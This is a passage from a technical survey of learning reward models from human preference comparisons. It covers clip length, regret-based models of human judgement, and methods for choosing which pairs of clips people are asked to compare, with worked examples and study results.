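To see what lengths the formula favours, take a discount factor of 0.99, an end-value error of up to 20 and $\delta=0.05$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible value of a policy is 100. The limit on the error is then:

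| Steps per clip | 100,000 frames | 1,000,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| 230 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| 370 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.2 | 6.1 |

The limit is lowest near 230 steps for 100,000 frames and near 370 for a million. A larger budget provides plenty of clips even if each is long, so it makes sense to use longer ones and depend less on the teacher's guesses. These lengths are only illustrative, because they depend heavily on the assumed end-value error and the proposition treats the judgement of each clip as a number, whereas a comparison gives at most one bit.

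Assmus and colleagues got closer to numerical feedback by collecting 50 simulated answers about every pair. If 31 of the 50 answers (62%) are for the first clip, inverting the logistic function gives a difference in return of about 0.5.

One experiment compared training on clips of 5, 20 or 50 steps with three methods that use whole runs, on the Ant, Half-Cheetah and Swimmer tasks. Every method recorded ten runs before each of its 100 policy updates, and two of the whole-run methods compared all 45 possible pairs of these runs. The clips had the same total number of frames as those 45 pairs.

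As the runs became longer, agents trained on clips did better per step on Ant and Swimmer and equally well on Half-Cheetah. Agents trained on whole runs mostly got worse or stayed the same, though one of the three whole-run methods also improved on Ant. With the longest runs, the best of the three clip lengths on each robot beat every whole-run method. Choosing the best length favors clips somewhat, and the methods also differ in ways other than length.

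Two features of the simulation favoured clips more than a study with people would. First, each length was given the same amount of footage, so shorter clips produced many more answers. With 1,000-step runs, 45 pairs of whole runs contain 90,000 frames, enough for 900 pairs of 50-step clips or 9,000 pairs of five-step clips. If a person needed two seconds to get oriented in each pair, that alone would take 30 minutes for the 50-step clips and 5 hours for the five-step clips, with one answer per pair and for only one of the 100 updates. Second, the simulated teacher calculated a clip's end value from the rewards the agent earned afterwards, which a person watching five steps of a running robot would not know.

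In another Half-Cheetah experiment, Assmus and colleagues tested clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest. They averaged each result over 4,000 training runs, so chance had little influence. The best length rose steadily with the budget, as Proposition 1 predicts. This supports the direction of the effect, but the longest clips had only 40 steps, so the experiment can't confirm best lengths in the hundreds.

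They found a similar advantage for short pieces of text. They trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic continuations of a prompt. Two existing methods compared whole continuations, while SP3O split them into sentences and compared those. A program that scores toxicity replaced the human judge, and a text counted as preferred if its score was at least 0.05 lower than the other's.

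With continuations of up to 64 tokens (words or parts of words), comparing sentences worked about as well as the better of the two existing methods. With a limit of 128 or 256 tokens, training on sentences reduced toxicity sooner than it had at 64, while both methods that used whole continuations became slower. The longer continuations provided more sentence pairs from the same amount of text. Comparing sentences suits toxicity because an insult is usually recognisable within one sentence. A judge would need to read more than one sentence to assess a quality such as whether an argument holds together.

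### The case for whole runs

Short clips can leave out the event that matters most. Suppose a robot works for 1,000 steps per run and drops a cup in one run out of ten. If people compare 100 pairs of whole runs, about 20 of the 200 runs will include a dropped cup. If they compare random 25-step clips instead, they will see the moment of the drop only about once in every 200 comparisons. The reward model might then never learn that dropping cups is bad, even if people answer every question correctly.

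Clips can also make good behaviour look bad when its benefits come later. An agent that walks away from a locked door to fetch a key seems to be doing worse than one that stays by the door. Someone who watches the whole run sees why the detour was worthwhile. A clip may be enough for someone who knows the task, but only if it shows that the agent is heading for the key.

*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) shows how local judgements can mislead. Its method trains a robot on its own recorded attempts, each labelled with a computed quality score, and then requests the best quality at every step. Some robots got one label per run, and others got a label for each step based on the eight steps before and after it. On a task called Square, robots with whole-run labels succeeded 84.3% of the time after nine rounds of training, compared with 48.0%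 for those with local labels and 71.0% for those with both. On a harder task, Transport, the success rates were 13.3% with whole-run labels, 3.7% with local labels and 4.0% with both.

The local scores depended strongly on the stage of the task, since approaching an object looks different from inserting it. To correct for this, the researchers ranked each score only against others from the same tenth of the run, but the robot could still improve its local scores without getting closer to finishing. A program calculated all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show that people would make the same mistake. A person watching a clip might reward useful progress that the formula left out.

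Theoretical results are mixed on whether judging only whole runs requires more data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from the total reward of each run is not inherently harder than learning from a reward at every step, provided the recorded runs cover the relevant situations and actions well enough. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a case in which whole-run totals are enough to learn from but require more data than step-by-step rewards. The case has only two actions and their outcomes involve no chance, so the need for more data can only come from combining all the rewards into one number.

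Both results concern numerical totals. Comparing whole runs adds another problem, because by chance the better policy doesn't always produce the better run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always earns 1. The risky action earns 10 one time in ten and slightly less than 1 otherwise, say 0.9. The risky action earns 1.81 on average, so the agent should choose it. But a judge who compares one run of each prefers the safe action 90% of the time, so collecting more answers makes the algorithm more likely to choose the wrong action.

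Their solution is to show the judge a batch of runs for each action and ask which batch is better on average. With small batches, the risky batch wins whenever it includes at least one lucky run:

| Runs in each batch | Chance that the risky batch wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 16 | 81% |

The risky action needs batches of at least seven to win more than half the time. Zhang, Wei and Ying prove more generally that the better action wins more than half the time if the batch size is at least proportional to $D^2/\Delta^2$, where $D$ is the largest possible reward of a run and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the average rewards of the best action and any other. In a simulation based on their example, their algorithm settled on the wrong action with batches of two and four and found the right one with larger batches. The number of runs it needed fell as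 the batches grew, then rose because very large batches use many runs for each answer.

They argue that judging batches shouldn't be essentially harder than judging single runs, as long as the batches aren't too large. They did not test this with people, and their simulated judge never made a mistake. A person who compares two batches of seven has to watch 14 runs, remember them and average them, and the comparison gives at most one bit of information. Rating each run separately may be easier. A program can then average the scores, provided the scale gives the lucky runs a much higher score than the ordinary ones.

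### A procedure for picking a length

The studies above don't agree on a number of steps or seconds, and they shouldn't be expected to, since their tasks and their budgets differ. An experimenter can find a suitable length with a short trial:

1. Write down what a viewer has to see to tell good behaviour from bad, and measure how long it takes from the agent's action to its visible effect. If a thrown ball takes 3 seconds to reach the pins, a clip of 1 second can't show whether the throw was good. If the effect comes minutes later, plan to show whole runs, or speed up the footage.

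2. Choose three or four lengths, each about twice the one before, starting near the shortest that shows the effect. Cut them from the same recorded runs. Let a clip stop early if the attempt ends, as in the Hopper study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, where a robot that fell over produced a shorter clip.

3. Have the same people judge about 30 pairs of each length in random order, and let them answer "can't tell". Record the time per pair, including replays. Divide the number of usable answers by the total time. Invented results might look like this:

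| Clip length | Time per pair | Usable answers | Usable answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.0 s | 60% | 720 |
| 1 s | 3.4 s | 85% | 900 |
| 2 s | 5.2 s | 95% | 658 |
| 4 s | 9.0 s | 95% | 380 |

4. Drop any length that is clearly too short or too slow. Half-second clips give fewer usable answers per hour than one-second clips and show less, so they can go. Two-second clips remain worth testing, because they are better than one-second clips if each answer teaches at least 1.37 times as much.

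5. Repeat some of the pairs later in the session. In the steady-difference example, people at the best length for each answer would repeat their choice about 85% of the time. Agreement close to 50% suggests that the clips are too short to judge. Agreement close to 100% suggests that shorter clips, or pairs that are more alike, would teach more.

6. Fit a reward model to an equal number of minutes of answers at each remaining length, as in the direct test of comparisons against scores. This time, though, have the careful judges compare whole runs, because new clips of the same length would not reveal that a model had missed a rare failure or a delayed effect.

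7. Keep part of the budget, perhaps a tenth, for whole runs during the real training. If people think a run is poor but the reward model gives it a high return, look for the part of the run that the clips failed to show.

8. Test the length again once the agent has improved. Its attempts will be more alike, so people may need to see more of each one. Zhang and colleagues suggest in their survey that viewers could adjust the length themselves, or that the agent could adapt it to the detail of feedback it needs. If viewers set the length, record it with every answer, because the Bradley–Terry formula adds up the rewards in each clip and two clips of different lengths will differ in return even if the agent behaves equally well in both.

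## What people judge when they watch a clip

The Bradley–Terry formula adds up the rewards inside each clip, which assumes people ignore where the clip started and what is likely to happen after it ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people don't judge clips this way. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while another shows a car that was about to crash but is only scraped. Only the scrape lowers the reward inside a clip, so the formula gives a higher score to the clip that stops before the crash.

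They propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available.

### Summed reward and regret

The two models differ only in the number they assign to a clip:

$$R(\sigma)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\qquad\qquad \text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the expected returns from the advantage function, but for the best possible policy instead of the agent's own. Each term of the regret is an advantage with its sign reversed, so it is zero for a best action and positive for any other. Knox and colleagues put regret into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the return, with the clips swapped because less regret is better:

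$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1)]}}$$

If chance plays no part in the task, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel out, which leaves:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\left[R(\sigma)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the run. It starts four moves from the destination, so the best possible return is 46. In one clip, it makes three moves towards the destination and stops one move short. In the other, it drives the opposite way, picks up two coins, and ends up in a ditch it can't leave.

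| | Ends next to the destination | Ends in the ditch |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −3 | −1 |
| Best possible return from the end | 49 | 0 |
| Regret | 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0 | 46 − (−1 + 0) = 47 |

The summed-reward model predicts that people prefer the clip with the van in the ditch 88% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they almost never do. The three moves towards the ditch have regrets of 1, 1 and 45, so the last move accounts for nearly all of the total regret.

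The models make the same predictions about whole runs that start in the same state and reach the end of the task, provided chance plays no part. No reward comes after the end, so the summed reward leaves nothing out. In such tasks, the models' predictions differ because runs are cut into clips.

The regret and summed-reward models also make different predictions when the outcome depends on chance. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the clip of someone who doesn't buy one, while the summed-reward model predicts that they will prefer the clip of the winner. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the question is asked.

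### The delivery-van study

Knox and colleagues tested both models with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a van across a ten-by-ten grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers first taught the participants the rewards, described as dollars gained or lost, and had them drive the van themselves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

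The researchers excluded "can't tell" answers and the data from people who misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people. On answers held back for testing, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

Regret predicted people's choices better, but neither model predicted them well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to a probability of about 57% for the choices people actually made, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because every "same" answer adds at least 0.69 under either model.

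A second test supports the idea more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end, which the summed-reward model can't explain.

The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. The researchers divided the answers into groups and learned a reward from each group. With groups of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually scored a little higher. It had these advantages even though the researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than random driving without them.

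The participants had learned the exact rewards beforehand, though, and people teaching a robot to backflip can't do that. Regret is also harder to compute, because each time the algorithm adjusts the reward, the best possible behaviour may change, which would change the regret of every clip. Knox and colleagues approximated these values for a small grid and left larger tasks with neural networks to future work.

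### What perfect data would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked what an algorithm could learn from unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips. They prove that if people judge regret, the answers always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The answers can fail to do this in three situations if people judge summed reward.

If people judge clips by the sum of their rewards and never make mistakes, their answers may not show which action is better. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. People will always rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. If people made mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the frequency of those mistakes would reveal the size of the prize. Under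 the regret model, people prefer the better decision whatever its outcome, so even answers without mistakes show which action is better.

Another case is when runs can end at different times, because a constant shift in the rewards then matters. The third case is when clips last a single step. The answers then contain no information about how much future rewards should count, and changing the discount factor can change which policy is best.

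### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most systems assume that people judge a clip by its summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with simulated answers, works out what happens if people judge by regret instead. Summed reward and regret both add up one number per step, so the algorithm still fits the answers, but the numbers it learns are advantages. The system then trains the agent on them as if they were rewards.

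Using advantages as the reward does surprisingly little harm if they are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all worse actions have negative advantages, so the agent maximises its return by always taking a best action. It also learns faster, because the reward at each step immediately shows whether the action was good. In the van example, a move towards the destination loses the agent a point under the true reward but nothing under the advantage.

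This could help explain why people taught the Enduro agent better than the simulated teacher did in 2017, because credit for getting closer to overtaking resembles an advantage more than it resembles the game's reward.

But learned advantages have errors. Suppose they are all 1.5 too high, a constant shift that the answers can't correct. Driving one move away from the destination and back has a true total advantage of −2, but now appears to earn 1. The van can repeat this forever, while delivering the parcel ends the run. If the advantages are all too low, the agent quits early instead.

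Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds by comparing two ways of using the learned values. One agent treated them as rewards, and the other took the action with the highest value in each state, a choice that a constant error can't affect. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted the better method from whether the agent could earn a positive total by going round in a loop.

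A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the run has ended, with zero reward at every extra step. This gives the algorithm a fixed point of comparison and moves the values of the best actions closer to zero, though not all the way. Taking the highest-valued action avoids the problem altogether, but only if people judge regret. If they judge summed reward, an agent that follows this rule pursues immediate rewards, such as the coins.

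### When people don't know the best policy

The regret model assumes that people recognise the best action when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true when people know less about the task. They designed the delivery task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find from most squares, and regret still predicted people's answers better. A larger gap in knowledge, such as a beginner judging a surgical robot, could change that result.

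A compromise is to assume that people add up the rewards in the clip and then add what they expect the agent on view to earn afterwards:

$$R(\sigma)+V^\pi(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy rather than the best one. The teacher in SP3O judges clips this way. Marklund and Van Roy proposed a related model in 2024. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes their model as dropping the assumptions that the agent will act perfectly after the clip and that the viewer knows how the task works.

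Suppose a clip shows a walking robot stepping onto a narrow bridge, which is a shortcut for a robot with good balance. Someone thinking of the best policy prefers this clip to one of the robot taking the long way round, while someone who expects this robot to fall off prefers the long way. The second person would change their answer once the robot had learned to balance, so their old comparisons would become misleading, as old scores do.

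### Clips from different stages of a task

Many tasks have stages, such as reaching for a window handle and then pulling it. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of 20-step clips of an expert robot opening a window and asked which clip in each pair was more useful for completing the task. People clearly preferred clips from later in the run.

Both clips show an expert whose actions are all close to the best available, so both have almost no regret, and the regret model predicts that people will choose each about half the time. People instead seem to have favoured the clip in which the robot was closer to finishing, perhaps partly because the question mentioned completing the task. They apparently did not adjust for the value of the starting state, which regret subtracts.

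Such answers don't help an agent choose between two ways of reaching for the handle. If a task has five equally long stages and the experimenters pair clips at random, only a fifth of the pairs contain two clips from the same stage. If people always prefer the later stage, their answers to the other four fifths show only the order of the stages. Luan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of questions needed grows with the square of the number of stages when clips are paired at random, but only linearly when both clips come from the same stage.

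Their method, STAIR, finds such pairs without anyone having to define the stages:

1. From the agent's recent runs, a network learns how hard it is to get from one state to another under the current policy. States that the agent easily reaches from each other probably belong to the same stage.
2. For each possible pair of clips, the method averages four of these distances: between the two starts, between the two ends, and between each clip's start and the other's end.
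3. It prefers pairs with a small average distance on whose outcome several reward models disagree.
4. It updates the distances as the agent improves.

Luan and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE, an existing method that chose pairs by disagreement alone. These are the success rates of a robot arm learning to open a door, with answers from a simulated teacher:

| Answers | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
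| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 93% |

The results with 500 answers varied widely between runs. The simulated teacher compared exact totals and was never confused by pairs from different stages, so the gain must come from asking more useful questions. People might gain even more if same-stage pairs are also easier to judge. In a separate test, people judged STAIR's pairs to be from the same stage more often than PEBBLE's, but the results in the table include no human answers.

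### Successful but clumsy

People's answers can conflict with the true reward even when both clips show the same task. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) started with a rough hand-written reward and used people's comparisons to learn a correction to it. In the human study, five volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The screen showed each clip's true return above the video, as a guide for close calls.

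In some pairs, most of the volunteers chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues give an example but don't report how often this happened. The volunteers could see the returns, so they can't simply have misjudged which clip scored higher.

Whether these answers were mistakes depends on the goal. If the robot only has to open the window, penalising clumsiness teaches it something irrelevant and may discourage an awkward movement that works. If people will work beside the robot, the smooth movement may be better, and the "true" reward may be incomplete. A short clip makes it harder to tell whether an answer was a mistake, because it may not show whether the clumsy movement opened the window.

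The agents in the human study still learned faster than agents trained with PEBBLE, perhaps because the hand-written reward made them depend less on each answer. In a separate simulation of button-pressing, Cao and colleagues reversed 10% of the answers at random. An existing method without a hand-written reward succeeded 16% of the time, while their method with a simple distance reward succeeded 99%. With 15% reversed, the rates were 2% and 46%. But a shared dislike of clumsy movements isn't random, so collecting more answers would reinforce it.

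### Why one study chose whole runs

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also corrected a hand-written reward using comparisons, but a program supplied all the answers. The program was meant to answer as people would, which, according to Knox's findings, meant judging clips by regret. Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return from every state, and this would have taken too much computation in the paper's simulations of traffic, epidemics and insulin treatment.

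Comparing whole runs by summed reward solved this, because the two models agree when runs start and end in the same states, but it made credit assignment much harder. A run of the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps, so each comparison of two runs covers 11,520 steps. The researchers suspect that this is why their results were noisy.

The method makes the problem more manageable by relying on the hand-written reward. It is designed to leave that reward unchanged where it already ranks two runs correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method mainly lowers the rewards in the rejected run, based on the assumption that the hand-written reward scored some bad behaviour too highly.

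This is a good reason to use whole runs in a simulation, but a weaker reason to use them in studies with people. People who watch clips can judge for themselves what is likely to happen afterwards, and the algorithm can use a formula that takes this into account. The study also provides no evidence that people can accurately compare two runs of several thousand steps.

### What a designer can do

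Starting both clips in the same state, as Wilson and colleagues did, stops people from favouring one because it began closer to the goal. If a physical robot can't return to a chosen state, the designer can pair clips from the same stage instead. Matching the starts isn't enough on its own. The two vans above start in the same place, but the models still give different answers because of where the vans end.

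A designer can also play about a second of footage before and after each clip, with a coloured border around the part to judge. The footage before the clip shows whether the agent was already in trouble, and the footage after it shows what happened next, so people don't have to guess. For a clip of 1.5 seconds, one extra second on each side more than doubles the viewing time. People may also judge the extra footage despite the border, in which case the algorithm should add up the rewards over everything they saw.

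Another option is to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the delivery task to test whether they could bring people's answers closer to a chosen formula:

| Change | People per group | Closer to summed reward | Closer to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's sum or regret on screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it on one task, then test on another | 10 | Yes | No |
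| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

Showing people the numbers isn't practical, because if the reward can already be calculated, there is no need to learn it. Training is practical, but the researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new task tired people out. On the new task, untrained people's answers were closer to regret than the trained group's answers were to summed reward.

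The researchers tried rewording the question, which takes no extra effort. To encourage people to judge summed reward, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage people to judge regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both questions led to better learned rewards, even though the second barely changed how well regret predicted the answers. Each group had nine people, so these results are only suggestive.

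Matching the formula more closely doesn't always help the agent. When people were trained to judge summed reward on the original task, the rewards learned from their answers were worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to the identification problems described above. All the participants in these experiments knew the true reward, so training may work less well when people have only a rough idea of what they want.

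Finally, people should be able to say that they cannot compare two clips, and the software should record this separately from a tie. The algorithm treats a tie as evidence that the clips have about equal value. If someone presses "tie" because they can't compare a clip of a robot reaching for a cup with one of it pouring, the algorithm moves the two predicted returns closer together for no good reason. Christiano's and Knox's groups both discarded "can't tell" answers, which avoids this problem but wastes the time people spent watching. If people often give that answer, the designer should check whether the pairs mix different stages of the task or leave out too much of what happened before and after.

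## Which clips to pair and what else to record

If the reward model already predicts that a person will almost certainly prefer a clip of a running robot to one of a fallen robot, the person's answer adds very little information. Experimenters can learn more from each minute of the person's time by asking about pairs whose answers are harder to predict. They can also record more about each judgement than which clip the person preferred.

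### Disagreement and information gain

The most common selection method comes from the 2017 experiments and shows people the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differ most. The predictions are similar for pairs like the ones people have already judged, and may differ widely for the rest. This method takes people no extra time, but in 2017 agents did better on some tasks with random pairs.

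Expected information gain is a more exact measure of what an answer should reveal. Suppose $M$ reward models are equally plausible, model $m$ predicts a probability $p_m$ that a person will prefer the first clip, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. The gain in bits is:

$$\text{gain}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)\qquad\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The function $H$ measures how uncertain a two-way answer is. It is 1 bit at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. The first term is the uncertainty before anyone asks the question, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right. With two models, four pairs might look like this:

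| | Model A | Model B | Average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models unsure | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Slight disagreement | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.03 bits |
| Confident disagreement | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Same winner, different confidence | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 0.09 bits |

In the third row, either answer raises the probability of the model that predicted it from 50% to 90%. In the first row, both models give each answer a 50% chance, so neither answer can favour one model over the other. A simpler rule, entropy selection, picks the pairs whose average prediction is closest to 50%. It rates the first three rows equally, including the useless first row.

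### Questions that people can answer

Entropy selection can therefore pick two clips that are nearly identical. Disagreement selection avoids exact copies, because each model predicts the same return for both, but it can still pick clips that differ in ways people barely notice, such as the angle of one joint. People often judge such pairs wrongly. They also judge them slowly, as White and colleagues found with similar Half-Cheetah clips.

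The information-gain formula does not detect this problem if the models are too confident. Suppose two clips are almost equally good, but three reward models predict differences in return of 2, 0 and −2. The models then put the chance that a person prefers the first clip at 88%, 50% and 12%, and the formula gives a sizable gain of 0.32 bits. A person who can hardly tell the clips apart picks one almost at random. Picking the first clip raises the probability of the first model from 33% to 59%, and picking the second raises that of the third model by the same amount. Either way, the algorithm becomes more confident in a model that is wrong about this pair.

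Bıyık, Palan and colleagues looked for questions that people would find easy to answer in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). An earlier method chose the question expected to rule out the most candidate rewards, but they pointed out that showing the same clip twice could satisfy this criterion perfectly. They used information gain instead, which subtracts the person's own uncertainty and so favors questions that the algorithm can't predict the answer to but the person can answer confidently. They also let people say that two options were about equal, and stopped asking when the expected gain was too small to justify another question. In a user study, people found the questions easier and the algorithm learned the reward faster.

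This works only if the models predict realistically how uncertain people will be. In the example above, the remedy is to make the models less confident on pairs that people found difficult in a pilot. One way to do this is to fit a rule that predicts the share of "can't tell" answers from how far apart the clips are.

Difficulty also affects how long a pair takes to answer, so it makes sense to divide the expected information gain by the expected answering time. A pair that offers 0.4 bits but takes 10 seconds gives 2.4 bits per minute. One that offers 0.25 bits but takes 4 seconds gives 3.75 bits per minute, so it is the better question even though it yields less information per label.

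### Selecting for visible motion or high reward

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, tried to make pairs easier to judge with a rule based on movement. They objected that uncertainty-based selection can pick clips in which the robot hardly moves, which are hard to label and say little about the task. Their method chooses pairs in three steps:

1. It draws random pairs of 50-step clips from the robot's recorded behaviour.
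2. It keeps the 30% with the most motion, measured by how widely the positions of the robot's hand are spread out.
3. From these, it picks the pairs in which the two hands move in the most different directions.

SENIOR also gives the robot a bonus for visiting places that are common in the clips people preferred but that it has rarely visited. When Ni and colleagues added both this bonus and SENIOR's pair selection to a method called MRN, its average success rate on six simulated robot-arm tasks rose from 54% to 97% with the same number of labels. On a task where the arm locks a door, SENIOR succeeded almost every time with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Each part also helped on its own, so pair selection alone doesn't explain the fourfold reduction in labels.

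A program supplied all the labels by comparing exact rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether people find pairs with visible motion easier to compare, which is the main reason for choosing them. If people do, the rule could reduce labeling time by a larger proportion than it reduces the number of labels. Avoiding mistakes could also matter a great deal, since performance dropped sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong. The rule would be a poor choice for a task such as holding a tray still, where the best clips contain the least motion.

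*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead selects pairs optimistically, favouring clips whose predicted rewards are high but still uncertain. The idea is that an agent needs accurate rewards for behaviour it might adopt, but gains little from precise rewards for its worst attempts. *UBP2* ranks pairs from all the recorded behaviour, whereas most methods choose the best pairs from a small random batch.

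On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the method's success rate averaged 76.1% over the whole of training, but only 69.3% when the researchers turned off just the optimistic selection of pairs. Optimistic selection also beat disagreement and entropy selection on difficult tasks. Earlier methods averaged about 61%. Part of the lead over them comes from the rest of the method, which plans the robot's movements to explore uncertain situations.

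These gains were measured for a fixed number of labels from a simulated teacher, and they might be smaller with human teachers. Late in training, the clips with the highest predicted rewards are all competent attempts at the same task, and people are slow to judge pairs like that. Dividing the gains by the expected answering time would correct for this, but Nabail and colleagues had no human answering times.

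### Ranking several clips

A person can also rank several clips at once. A ranking of $k$ clips orders $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking five clips gives the algorithm ten comparisons from what may count as a single label. But the ten comparisons aren't independent. Five clips can be in 120 different orders, so the ranking carries at most $\log_2 120$, or 6.9 bits. Sorting five clips also takes the person about seven mental comparisons.

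Ranking mainly saves watching time. If each decision takes 2 seconds, a person can rank five 2-second clips in about 24 seconds by watching them one at a time and making seven decisions. In the same time, they could judge six separate pairs shown side by side, for up to 6 bits, so ranking gains little. With 60-second runs, ranking takes just over 5 minutes, which is enough time to judge fewer than three separate pairs if the runs play one after the other. Ranking is then more than twice as efficient, as long as the person can remember five runs.

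*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeqRank, a method that gets some of this benefit without asking people to remember so much. They still compare two clips at a time, but one of them is a clip they have already judged. The software then adds further pairs by assuming that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A.

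SeqRank has two versions. The sequential version compares each new clip with the one before it, and the root version compares it with the best so far. Suppose four clips with values of 2, 5, 1 and 8 arrive in that order. In the root version, the person prefers 5 to 2, 5 to 1 and 8 to 5, and the software infers that 8 also beats 2 and 1, so three answers give five pairs. In the sequential version, the third question compares 8 with 1 instead of 5, and the software can't infer any extra pairs. In a long sequence of clips in random order, the sequential version averages 1.39 pairs per answer and the root version approaches 2.

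The root version gains less than its number of pairs suggests. If the clips arrive in random order, the chance that the fiftieth is the best so far is 2%, so the answer gives at most 0.14 bits of information. The root version therefore produces the most pairs per answer when the answers are most predictable. SeqRank limits this by starting a new sequence in each round of questions. One wrong answer can also put several inferred pairs in the wrong order.

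With a simulated teacher that never made mistakes and the same number of answers, the average reward on five walking, running and hopping tasks was 29% higher with root comparisons than with separate pairs. On six robot-arm tasks, the success rate was 25% higher. Hwang and colleagues also ran a study with 35 people, five of whom trained agents from scratch with 200 answers. Their agents earned 47.7% more reward with root comparisons than with separate pairs. The other 30 people only refined agents that had already learned from simulated answers.

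These gains are per label, but people probably also save time, because a hundred root comparisons involve 101 different clips instead of 200 and the viewer already knows one clip in each pair. Participants gave the root version an average satisfaction score of 3.93 out of 5, against 2.20 for separate pairs, and said it was convenient to compare new clips with their favourite.

### Comparing groups of clips

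A single answer can also compare two groups of clips. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) used such comparisons to learn how a user wanted a robot to search a house. The robot could already follow any mixture of five goals, such as speed, thorough exploration and avoiding collisions, so the algorithm only had to learn the user's weights. Every run in a group used the same weights. A robot's caution is easier to recognise in two runs than in one, where it may look fast by luck.

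Real users answered the questions for five scenarios, such as a search that should not wake a sleeping child. Other people then judged whether the resulting behaviour suited the scenario:

| Runs in each group | Answers | Runs shown | Judged to suit the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary pairs) | 50 | 100 | 55.2% |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 65.0% |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 58.8% |

All three methods showed 100 runs, so pairs of two-run groups did better with the same amount of footage and half as many answers. They probably did better per minute too, unless each decision took much longer, but the researchers report no times. The methods also calculated weights from the answers differently, which may explain some of the difference.

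*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to learning a reward from scratch. The software sorts the recorded clips into a tree of similar behaviours and displays it as a circular chart. The user picks two branches, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the goal. Lines on the chart mark past comparisons and comparisons on which the reward models disagree.

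One answer comparing two groups of eight clips implies 64 pairs. The software uses only eight of them, with every clip in at least one pair. When Kompatscher and colleagues used all 64, the agents often got stuck on mediocre behaviour, presumably because so many pairs from one judgement outweighed everything else.

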